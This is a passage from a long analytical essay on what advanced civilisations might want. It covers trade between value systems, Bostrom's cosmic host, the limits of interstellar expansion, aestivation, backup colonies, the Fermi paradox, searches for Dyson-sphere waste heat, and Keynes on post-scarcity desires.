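so one group can gain only what the other loses. They might still agree not to fight, but they have nothing to exchange.

A compromise experience could still make a deal worthwhile. If each group thought it 80 per cent as good as its favourite, using all the resources for it would give each group 800, instead of the 500 from an equal split. Both groups would gain only if each thought the compromise more than 50 per cent as good as its favourite. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely when both goals are very specific. In their example, two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

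Trade can also fail for political reasons. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the correct view. A majority might ban things that a minority values highly. Bargaining also lets groups threaten one another.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Civilisations that keep different goals might still follow the same rules. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) defines the "cosmic host" as the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the cosmos as a whole. Its members could be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

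Its members might share norms because they developed in similar ways, or because they met and negotiated. They might also coordinate without any contact, by predicting how others reason. Suppose the gardeners care about gardens everywhere, and theorem-provers beyond their reach care about theorems everywhere. Each group can give up 1 unit of its own goal to produce 3 units of the other's. Neither will ever learn what the other did. If the gardeners take their own decision to help as evidence that the theorem-provers will help too, and this raises the probability by c, helping changes their expected score by

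3c − 1.

The gardeners should therefore help if c is more than a third. If they considered only what their actions would cause, they would refuse, because nothing they do can affect the theorem-provers.

Bostrom argues that humans would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms and to build superintelligence that does the same. He compares this to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with people who want the window open. You may have a moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. He also asks why humans, with their peculiar evolutionary history, should be better at finding moral truths than the host's other members.

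The main doubt is whether these norms exist and, if they do, whether anyone can find out what they are. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) points out that the idea holds only if advanced civilisations are rational in some sense, coordinate across vast distances and have stable preferences about the cosmos, and if those preferences can be discovered and give others reasons to comply. If one member is much stronger than the rest, the norms may be rules it imposes on the others instead of shared ones. Coordination without contact fails if alien minds reason too differently, because c would then be close to zero. Bostrom himself allows that the host's members might be in conflict.

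Even if the norms exist, they may not require civilisations to want the same things. Bostrom suggests they might let each civilisation use part of its resources for its own purposes. The gardeners could then keep tending planets and the theorem-provers proving theorems, as long as both followed the common rules.

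## How much a civilisation could use, and when more stops helping

A civilisation could have enormous resources even if it left its neighbours alone. In *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, Sandberg estimates that habitats around the Sun could hold at least 10 trillion people. Settling the Milky Way would allow at least 10²⁹, and spreading to other galaxies at least 10³⁸. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, so 10²⁹ people would be 400,000 trillion per star. A population of 10 trillion would therefore leave most of the Sun's capacity unused, and Sandberg expects the real limit to be many orders of magnitude higher.

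The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Shared among 10 trillion people, that would be 38 trillion watts each, about twice what all of humanity uses today.

### The cost of reaching other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out what it would take to send a self-copying probe to every galaxy within reach. Their plan begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. The panels power machines that dig up the planet, turn half of its material into solar collectors and put these into orbit around the Sun. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. Because growth is exponential, Mercury would be gone after 31 years even if each batch of material took five years to process.

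In their design, the probe's self-copying part weighs only 30 grams. Most of the rest is fuel for slowing down at its destination, so the energy needed to launch a probe depends on the type of rocket. The last column shows how long the collectors would have to run to launch all the probes, if they turned a third of the sunlight into usable power and the launchers wasted half of that.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Collecting time |
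|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the self-copying part weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious 1980 design, the collecting times would range from about 900 to 11,400 years. These are still far shorter than the billions of years the longest journeys would take.

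Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are about rocket efficiency and dust. A speck of dust can destroy an unshielded probe, and the number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the density of the dust. They calculate that at 99 per cent of light speed, about 31 probes must set out for the most distant galaxies. Ten times as much dust would raise this to about 700 trillion. They say that so much dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the small collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. But by their formula, at 80 per cent of light speed the same increase in dust would raise the number needed from under 2 to at most about 1,000.

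### Galaxies that slip out of reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so anything sent towards a distant enough galaxy will never arrive, even at the speed of light. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls the region we can still influence the "affectable universe". *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022) puts its current edge 16.6 billion light years away.

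Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that this region loses about one part in five billion of its galaxies each year. A civilisation that waited a million years before setting out would therefore lose about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies it could have reached. If it valued galaxies in proportion to their number, the wait would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk of ruin by more than about 0.02 percentage points.

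Expansion also cuts off colonies from their founders. Olson treats the 16.6 billion light years as a budget that journeys and messages use up. A wave of colonists moving at a fraction v of light speed uses R/v of the budget to reach a galaxy at distance R, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each message between the new colony and home uses another R. The greatest distance that allows n messages, sent in turn and starting with the colony's, is therefore given by

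R/v + nR = 16.6, so R = 16.6v / (1 + vn).

Colonists travelling at 80 per cent of light speed can get as far as 13.3 billion light years from home. But colonies more than 7.4 billion light years away can never get a message home, and they occupy 83 per cent of the final volume. This share rises to seven-eighths as the colonists' speed approaches that of light.

Olson's colonists stop at each galaxy and relaunch at full speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast, so they gradually lose speed relative to the galaxies they pass. A probe launched at 80 per cent of light speed travels only about 7.6 billion light years. Relaunching would bring roughly five times as many galaxies within reach, but it means more generations of colonies and so more chances for selection to change their goals.

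As Olson points out, a civilisation that wants distant resources only for the sake of its home planet, like the one Bostrom imagined, should stop expanding at the distance beyond which nothing can return. A colony farther out would not even help defend the planet, since an enemy that arose there later could never reach home. The happiness-maximisers have no such reason to stop, because they value hedonium even if they never hear of it.

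### Whether to wait for a colder universe

According to Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, how much computation a civilisation gets from its energy depends heavily on when it spends it. They start from the Landauer limit, the least energy a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit:

E = kT ln 2.

T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, meaning it could run every step backwards. But it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors, and no computer can avoid errors for ever.

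Sandberg and colleagues assume that the heat ends up in the radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 kelvin. At that temperature, one joule is enough for about 4 × 10²² erasures. The radiation cools as space expands, reaching a floor of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin after about 1.4 trillion years, when one joule would be enough for about 4 × 10⁵² erasures. A civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should therefore gather its resources early and lie dormant until the universe is cold. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. By their figures, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy at the end of the wait, would power about a hundred times as much computation as burning the whole observable universe now.

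The wait need not feel long, because software minds could pause themselves. But the full 10³⁰-fold gain may be impractical, because near the final temperature a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues think 10⁻⁸ kelvin is a more realistic working temperature. The background will get that cold in about 270 billion years, when the gain would be roughly 300 million-fold.

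Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation need not send its heat into the background radiation. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Anything less disordered than it could be can absorb that entropy, one bit for each bit erased.

Take two equal blocks of matter at 400 and 100 kelvin. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between them can power the erasures and push the entropy into the colder block, until both blocks are at 250 kelvin. If each block has a heat capacity of C, the number of bits erased is at most

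(C/k) × log₂(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 0.64 C/k.

This formula does not include the temperature of the background radiation, so the blocks allow as many erasures today as in a trillion years.

Sandberg and colleagues accepted that a civilisation could use an ordered store of some kind to erase information, but thought that making one would take work unless the civilisation found it ready-made. The present universe has many ready-made stores, such as hot stars next to cold dust. A civilisation that had used up all such differences within its own matter could still enclose some of the background radiation in insulated containers and exploit the temperature difference between these and the rest. Each new container would need more matter, which is a reason to take even matter that is otherwise useless. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting helps only once a civilisation has taken all the matter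 it can reach and has none left to exploit in these ways.

Their reply seems right, although they admit that both sides rely on a simple model that leaves out, for example, the falling density of the radiation. If it is right, the theorem-provers have little reason to sleep and an extra reason to expand. They would also have less reason to give up nearby resources in exchange for far-future ones, as they did in their trade with the gardeners.

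### Goals that are nearly met

More resources help some civilisations much less than others. A simple utility function for a satiable goal is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k),

where x is the amount of resources a civilisation has. Here k is no longer Boltzmann's constant but an amount of resources that sets how quickly the goal fills up. With k the civilisation scores 0.63, with 2k it scores 0.86, and with 5k it scores 0.993. It can never score more than 1.

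For a civilisation at 5k, doubling its resources would add only about 0.007. If it also has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, cutting that chance to 0.1 per cent would add about 0.009, so it should choose safety over doubling its resources. Safety is the better choice above about 4.7k. At 10k, another doubling would add less than 0.00005, while the same improvement in safety would still add 0.009.

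An insatiable goal reverses these priorities. If the theorem-provers value each unit of resources equally, so that u(x) = x, doubling their resources adds 100 per cent to their score, while the improvement in safety adds less than 1 per cent. They should accept any risk of ruin below 50 per cent to double their resources, whereas the satisfied civilisation at 5k should accept no more than about 0.7 per cent.

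A civilisation whose goal has a ceiling may still never have enough resources to get close to it. If k is a trillion galaxies, a civilisation that owned all 4.1 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's most ambitious plan would score only 0.004, and doubling its resources would almost double its score. For the uploaded humanity that runs on solar panels in the Sahara, however, k might be much smaller than one planet. We therefore need to know k, as well as whether a goal has a ceiling, to predict how such civilisations will behave.

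### Expanding for safety

A satisfied civilisation may still expand if that makes it safer. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that civilisations probably collapse through bad luck, since their risk of collapse does not seem to rise with age. He thinks the best protection is backup civilisations that can resettle wherever one fails. If each site has a 1 per cent chance of destruction over some period, and the disasters are independent, two sites reduce the risk of total loss to 1 in 10,000 and five sites to 1 in 10 billion. But if there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of something that destroys every site, such as a flaw in software they all use, adding sites cannot bring the risk of total loss below 0.1 per cent.

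Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, turns the case for backups into a condition. A civilisation should make them if

pV > c,

where V is the value it places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and living things, p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation with only one site, and c is the cost of the backups. Ivliev argues that c is tiny. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. At that rate, the Sun gives off enough energy in about a billionth of a second to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems that Ivliev counts within 100 light years.

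This is one author's conceptual model, and it is too simple as it stands. It measures V as a value but c as a share of the civilisation's energy budget, so it needs a common unit. It also assumes that the backups work and do no harm. Suppose they work with probability q, and have a probability r of destroying the civilisation that made them. The condition is then closer to

(qp − r)V > c.

If p is 1 per cent, q is 90 per cent and r is 0.1 per cent, the backups are worth 0.8 per cent of V. If r is 1 per cent, the civilisation should refuse them even if they take no resources to build. Ivliev would limit how many copies the probes can make and let the probes' makers shut them down, but a shutdown order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light years away.

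What counts as survival also depends on the goal. A second biosphere around another star is a backup if the gardeners want living planets to exist somewhere, but not if they care only about the planet they came from.

The desire for backups can also be satisfied. If ten independent sites each have a 1 per cent risk of being lost, the chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10²⁰, so an eleventh makes almost no difference. Backups could therefore explain why a satisfied civilisation settles a few dozen star systems, but not why it would settle millions of galaxies.

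Fear of other agents could lead a civilisation to expand much further. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that it might want to stop its own dissidents from escaping, or stop other civilisations from taking galaxies whose resources they could use against it. It could then fill the reachable universe with unobtrusive "police probes" even if it had no use for the galaxies. If every civilisation expects the others to reason this way, each has a motive to reach the galaxies first.

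### The case for staying compact

The futurist John Smart predicts the opposite. According to *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), a universal process of development leads all sufficiently advanced civilisations into "inner space". Smart later described them as moving into ever smaller and denser domains, with ever more capacity for simulation and feeling, until they reach something like a black hole. A passage quoted in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) compares civilisations that stay in ordinary space to rare failures of biological development.

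Density does help, because the parts of a smaller computer can work together much faster. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth but only three millionths of a second to cross a kilometre. The comparison with biology is weaker, because embryos of one species develop alike by inheriting similar genes, whereas civilisations around different stars have no common ancestor. Smart answers that the universe itself may reproduce and evolve, which is highly speculative.

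A single dense site is also easier to lose. Ivliev points out that a civilisation could devote nearly all its resources to inner space and still send out a few backups. Sending none would make sense only if more computation at home were always worth more than the extra safety. That might be true if the black-hole-like domains were invulnerable, but nobody knows whether a civilisation could live in one.

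Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues for compactness without relying on new physics. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps colonising, with a "city-state", which stays near its home star and concentrates on efficiency. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, his earlier paper with Robert Bradbury, also favoured small, compact civilisations. Ćirković thinks the urge to expand comes from biological needs, such as leaving offspring and filling every available habitat, which machines would not have. A dying star would not force a civilisation to leave either. Fusion turns less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the remnant holds at least ten times that amount. Empires would also suffer from wars, damage alien biospheres, and need armed forces that their rulers could turn against their own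 citizens.

Losing these biological urges would not remove other reasons to expand. The theorem-provers may not want offspring, but they could run more computers on the energy of two stars than of one. A long-lasting local energy supply is enough only if it can meet a civilisation's goals.

Ćirković's argument about safety depends largely on his definition, which counts a civilisation as advanced only if it is already immune to most threats to its existence. If p is close to zero, backups bring almost no benefit, and even a small risk from colonies is a reason not to found them. But a younger civilisation might need backups to survive until it reached that stage. Sandberg and colleagues also note that staying at home is risky if expansive civilisations are around. Ćirković's city-states would watch the galaxy with telescopes and tiny probes, but detecting an approaching rival that controlled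 a billion stars would not be enough to stop it.

Slow communication is a better argument for keeping a mind compact than for keeping a civilisation compact. A message would take 326 million years to cross the supercluster-sized civilisation that Sandberg and colleagues describe. Olson calculates that the Milky Way and the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group could exchange only about 2,770 messages before the expansion of the universe cut them off for ever. The Milky Way and the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70. A mind spread over such distances could hardly think, but a civilisation could still use distant settlements as backups, since a backup has to be able to manage alone. Isolation may even make them safer, because a faulty program or a tyrant's orders would take longer to reach them.

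The risk of creating rivals is harder to deal with. A colony that nobody can supervise might change its goals, grow for a million years and come back stronger than its founders. Sending archives that cannot copy themselves would reduce this risk, but an archive cannot resettle a ruined planet by itself. Another option is to settle very far away. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that fast voyages to galaxies about to move out of contact would protect a civilisation against its own internal wars. A colony so distant that its light could never reach its founders could never attack them. For gardeners who want living planets to exist somewhere, such a colony would be a nearly ideal backup, although they would never learn whether life had survived there.

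## What the absence of visible alien civilisations shows about goals

If many civilisations had a use for every star they could reach, astronomers should be able to see what some of them had built. So far, astronomers have found nothing. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?" According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016), the name first appeared in 1977, and the argument behind it comes from Michael Hart, who published it in 1975, and Frank Tipler, who extended it in 1980.

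### Hart and Tipler's argument

Hart started from the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth, which he called "Fact A". *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Borisenko, 2026) recounts that he considered technical, sociological, observational and temporal explanations for this absence, found none satisfactory, and concluded that the Galaxy probably contains nobody else. Tipler strengthened the argument by pointing out that a civilisation could send self-copying probes.

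A probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed could cross the Milky Way in 10 million years, about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Stopping to make copies would take longer, but most published estimates for settling the whole Galaxy are still around 10 million years. A civilisation that began a billion years ago would have had about a hundred times as long as it needed.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) note in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* that if settlement is this quick, most galaxies should either be fully settled or contain no spacefaring species.

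### Why a few exceptions would be enough

One possible answer is that civilisations could expand but don't want to. Suppose the Milky Way has produced 1,000 civilisations capable of interstellar travel, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of expanding visibly. The chance that none does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one in 23,000. For silence to be as likely as not, each civilisation's chance of expanding would have to be below 0.07 per cent.

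Even a 1 per cent chance of expansion is a demanding limit for a civilisation that lasts. To stay within it over 100 million years, the chance that some faction, colony or runaway machine starts to expand must average only about one in 10 billion each year, so it isn't enough for most members to be content at home. A singleton could forbid everyone to leave, but then we could learn little from the silence about what its members wanted, because it would mainly be evidence of what the singleton was able to prevent.

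The calculation assumes that civilisations decide independently. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests two ways a common cause might silence them. Selection on a cosmic scale might wipe out species that advertise themselves, or intelligent species might all see the danger and choose to be discreet. If there is a 10 per cent chance that such a cause operates everywhere, the chance of silence rises from 0.004 per cent to about 10 per cent.

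Staying hidden could be a convergent instrumental goal, but to explain the silence it would have to outweigh the benefits of expansion for every civilisation, including any that believed it was alone. If hunters that destroy other civilisations are responsible for the silence, they must be widespread enough to find their victims and quiet enough for us to have missed them.

### Short lives and quiet neighbours

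Civilisations might also die before they can expand. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, calculate how short their lives would have to be. They assume that the Milky Way has a million habitable Earth-like planets, that each can support life for 5 billion years, and that every one produces a technological civilisation exactly once. If these civilisations last L years on average, the number alive at any time is

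N = 10⁶ × L / (5 × 10⁹) = L / 5,000.

If ours is the only civilisation now, the lifetime of a civilisation (L) should be no more than about 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper limit under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction of how long civilisations last. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilisation, the limit would be 5 million years.

If 1 per cent of civilisations lasted a million years, they alone would bring the average lifespan to 10,000 years, twice the 5,000-year limit. Early death would therefore have to be nearly universal, and even then we could infer nothing from it about what a survivor would want.

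Ivliev describes a proposal by Sergey Popov that civilisations will delegate their largest decisions to AI, which will reject galactic expansion if its main attractions are prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that some civilisations with self-sustaining industry in space would still want scientific outposts or backups that need few resources, and he assumes they would keep these inconspicuous. He therefore recommends searching the Moon and asteroids for old machines. He thinks the simplest explanation for why nobody has found any is that no civilisation with such industry arose close enough to reach us.

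Even if civilisations expand quietly, their invisibility still needs an explanation that holds without exception. A Galaxy-wide network would have probes at a great many stars, and every probe would have to keep using little energy for as long as the network lasted.

Borisenko argues that cooperative civilisations are common, defend one another against aggressive expanders, and stop settling new planets once further settlement is no longer worthwhile. They could stop with anywhere between 1 and 99 per cent of habitable planets occupied, so Earth could be one of those left unsettled. Borisenko expects a neighbour within 100 light years, perhaps with a laser beacon that operates for about a day every decade. The argument holds only if the alliance defeats every hostile expander and all its members eventually find further expansion not worthwhile. The theorem-provers would not meet the second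 condition, because they can always use another star.

### Civilisations may be rare

If there are no other civilisations, we don't need to appeal to their goals to explain why we see none. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this is quite likely, and that it seems surprising only because people treat rough guesses as certain.

The number of detectable civilisations is usually estimated with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. To show why uncertainty about these factors matters, Sandberg and his co-authors use a toy model of nine factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2. If we replace each factor with its average of 0.1, the chance of a civilisation at any given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should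 then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead keep the full range of values, several factors may be small at once, and the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21 per cent. The expected number of civilisations is still 100, because in some cases the galaxy has far more than that.

The real uncertainty is far larger. Sandberg and colleagues use a range of roughly 200 orders of magnitude for the rate at which life begins on suitable planets. Before considering the lack of evidence for aliens, they find a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The lack of evidence raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which observations they include. The highest figures come from the absence of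 any settlement nearby.

These numbers depend on the authors' judgement of how little we know. When they instead recombined estimates from earlier publications, they got starting figures of 30 and 10 per cent, so an empty galaxy is unsurprising under either method.

In their analysis, the silence lowers the median estimate for the fraction of suitable planets with life by a factor of between 7 and about 10³⁷, but barely changes the estimate of how long civilisations last. This is because we know so little about how life begins that its rarity can easily account for the silence. They say this conclusion could change if the uncertainty about how life begins covered less than about seven orders of magnitude.

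### Humanity may be early

Hanson and his co-authors offer an explanation in which expanding civilisations are real but mostly out of sight. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding, visibly changes the regions it controls, and survives unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. Civilisations like ours can't arise independently in its territory. Their model has three parameters:

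- **The number of hard steps.** Life may have to pass through several very unlikely stages to become advanced. If there are n of them, the chance of completing them all in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. Hanson and his co-authors consider powers from 3 to 12, with 6 as a cautious middle estimate.
- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** They estimate this by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates at which such civilisations begin.
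- **The speed of expansion.** They infer that this is high, because we see no large alien territories in the sky.

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance of producing advanced life. Some small stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are suitable, nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future, and we would be surprisingly early. The existence of grabby civilisations would explain this, because other advanced life could evolve on its own only before they had taken all the space.

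High speed explains why we don't see expanding civilisations before they reach us. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started spreading from a billion light years away at 10 per cent of light speed would be visible from here for 9 billion years before it arrived. At 80 per cent, it would be visible for only 250 million years. Most observers whose region had not yet been reached would therefore see no other civilisations.

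Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. These estimates depend on the assumption that humans appeared early, which may be wrong if planets around small stars rarely support advanced life. Hanson and his co-authors reply that humans would still be early unless nearly all such planets were unsuitable, including ocean worlds, where life might develop very differently from life on Earth. The model also assumes that expansion is easy to see, which Ivliev disputes.

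We can infer little about final goals from the grabby aliens model, since patient groups with very different aims could expand equally fast. The model does limit how many quiet civilisations there can be. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect at least one other to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby. If the fraction is higher, our galaxy has probably always been nearly empty, and we can't infer anything about restraint from its silence.

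### Searches for waste heat

Astronomers can look for large energy use without knowing what the energy is for. A Dyson sphere is a structure, most plausibly a swarm of separate collectors, that captures a star's light. The star would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared, because the structure would absorb starlight and have to give off waste heat. A galaxy full of such swarms would change in the same way.

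Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) report the latest search of galaxies in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. They also review earlier searches by Brian Lacki (2016) and B.-L. Huang and colleagues (2026).

| Search | Galaxies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | About 100,000 | None turns more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat; 50 are bright enough in the infrared to be consistent with more than 50% |
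| Lacki | About 3 million | None is completely enclosed and almost as cold as the background radiation |
| Huang and colleagues | About 20,000 | Waste heat is at most 1.7–2.9% of the starlight of a typical galaxy like the Milky Way |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | No sign of waste heat; fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing 25% of their starlight |

The larger searches are cruder. Dust heated by young stars also glows in the infrared, so the 50 bright galaxies probably need no alien explanation. Huang's team left out galaxies that appeared to have intense star formation or active black holes, which could also have excluded a real civilisation. Curtis and colleagues modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and black hole together. In tests with artificial signals, they could detect swarms that captured 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies with little star formation. But 129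 galaxies is a small sample, and their result still allows one galaxy in 50 to have swarms that capture a quarter of its starlight.

A civilisation could also use most of a galaxy's stars without taking most of its light. Small stars far outnumber bright ones and last much longer, but give off much less light. Lacki suggested in 2019 that a civilisation seeking a stable energy supply might prefer small stars.

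In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) examined about 5 million stars in the Milky Way within roughly 1,000 light years of Earth. About 320,000 passed the first infrared checks. The team compared these with models of stars that had a Dyson sphere blocking at least 10 per cent of their light, then removed likely natural sources, such as young stars surrounded by dust. Seven candidates remained, labelled A to G, all small red stars.

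Most of these now look like chance alignments with distant galaxies. Radio observations traced the excess infrared light near candidate G to a galaxy with an active black hole. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine D and E, and found that the excess came from galaxies about one arcsecond from each star. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) report strong evidence of the same problem for B and C, and suggestive evidence for A. Only F has no sign of it. Of three candidates added later, H and J show marginal signs and I shows no clear ones. F and I could still be chance alignments, because the archival study had found nothing obviously wrong with D and E either.

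The original team had expected only a few such alignments. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a bright enough galaxy close enough to cause confusion, and applied this rate only to stars detected at both of the infrared wavelengths they needed. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may have been detected at both wavelengths only because a background galaxy added its light. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments, though later checks would have removed many of them. Zackrisson's team thinks faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

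### How much the silence says about goals

The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how likely we are to be alone. Suppose the Galaxy has either 1,000 other civilisations or none. Suppose also that we start with even odds between two views of goals. On the first, each civilisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of expanding visibly. On the second, none ever would. The table shows how far seeing no such expansion should move us towards the second view.

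| Initial chance that we are alone | Chance, given silence, that no civilisation would expand visibly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.996% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |

In the first row, the silence leaves little doubt about which view is right, but in the last row it hardly changes the original 50 per cent, because an empty galaxy would be silent whatever civilisations tend to want. A starting probability of 50 per cent is also generous for the second view, which allows no exceptions.

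The absence of visible civilisations is therefore good evidence that two claims are not both true: that technological civilisations are common and long-lived, and that a sizeable fraction of them seek resources in ways we could see. We can't tell from it which claim is false. If we are early, the second may even be true of the civilisations that will eventually control most of the universe.

The absence of visible civilisations is weaker evidence against resource-seeking that is hard to see. Civilisations might have turned inward, gone dormant until the universe is colder, or settled a few dozen stars as backups. These surveys would not detect the uploaded humanity that runs on solar panels in the Sahara, or gardeners who left most of their starlight to living planets. Theorem-provers who wanted every star would be much easier to detect, unless they were too far away for their light to have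 reached us.

Discovering life that began independently on another planet would suggest that life starts easily, and so reduce the chance that we are alone. The absence of visible civilisations would then be stronger evidence about how long civilisations last or what they choose to do, unless some later step towards intelligence is very rare.

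## What is left to want when material needs are met

A civilisation might also be hard to see because its members already have all the material goods they want. Under post-scarcity, such goods are so abundant that getting them takes almost no effort. The economist John Maynard Keynes asked what people would want in that condition.

### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that "progressive countries" would be four to eight times richer within a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought that without major wars or much population growth, humanity would by then have solved its economic problem or come close. Most people, he expected, would still need a little work to be content, and he suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the work that remained.

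Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which we feel whatever other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only if meeting them lifts us above other people. He thought abundance would soon meet the absolute needs. Relative needs may be insatiable, because the richer everyone becomes, the more it takes to stand out.

Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, found that rich countries are on track to match or exceed the income forecast by 2030. The think tank Avenir Suisse puts real income per person in Switzerland at about six times its 1930 level.

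Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week has done much worse, because working hours have fallen more slowly than he expected. Full-time workers in Switzerland worked about 47 hours a week in 1930, so a fifteen-hour week would have meant a cut of 68 per cent. The economic historian Robert Fogel, cited in a Jewish World Review column, calculated that average lifetime hours of paid work fell by 33 per cent, from 182,100 in 1880 to 122,400 in 1995.

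In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), Bostrom concluded that "greed has triumphed over sloth". People took most of their gains as consumption rather than leisure, and he thinks much of that consumption was meant to outdo the neighbours. Other causes probably contributed, and WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025) also points to power relations and women's unpaid work.

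Keynes also worried about people who can only value the future. He wrote that such a man loves his cat's kittens instead of his cat, and then only the kittens' kittens. In an example he borrowed from Lewis Carroll, a professor owes his tailor £2,000 and offers to double it if the tailor waits another year. The tailor always accepts, so he will never be paid. Happiness-maximisers who put off making hedonium while they can still expand are in a similar position, except that their growth must eventually stop.

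### What abundance cannot supply

Rank stays scarce however rich a civilisation becomes. A positional good is one whose value depends on how it compares with what others have. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. If one owns a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first needs a bigger one. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both.

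Suppose each person's satisfaction is their own wealth divided by the average,

sᵢ = xᵢ / x̄.

Making everyone a million times richer multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by a million, so nobody is any more satisfied. People could partly escape this by caring about different contests. A thousand people can each be the best at a different thing, but this only helps if they don't all care most about the same one.

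Unique objects are scarce because of their history. A mature technology might copy the *Mona Lisa* atom for atom, but the copy would not be the panel Leonardo painted. For the same reason, a civilisation attached to the particular planet it tends could not replace it with a perfect replica.

Other people's free choices are scarce in a different way, because using power to obtain them can destroy what one wanted. Someone who wants a friend's love could build a machine that adores him or rewire the friend's brain, but neither would help if he wants the friend to love him freely. People may also want some services only from other people. Bostrom suggests those of priests, prostitutes and politicians (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*).

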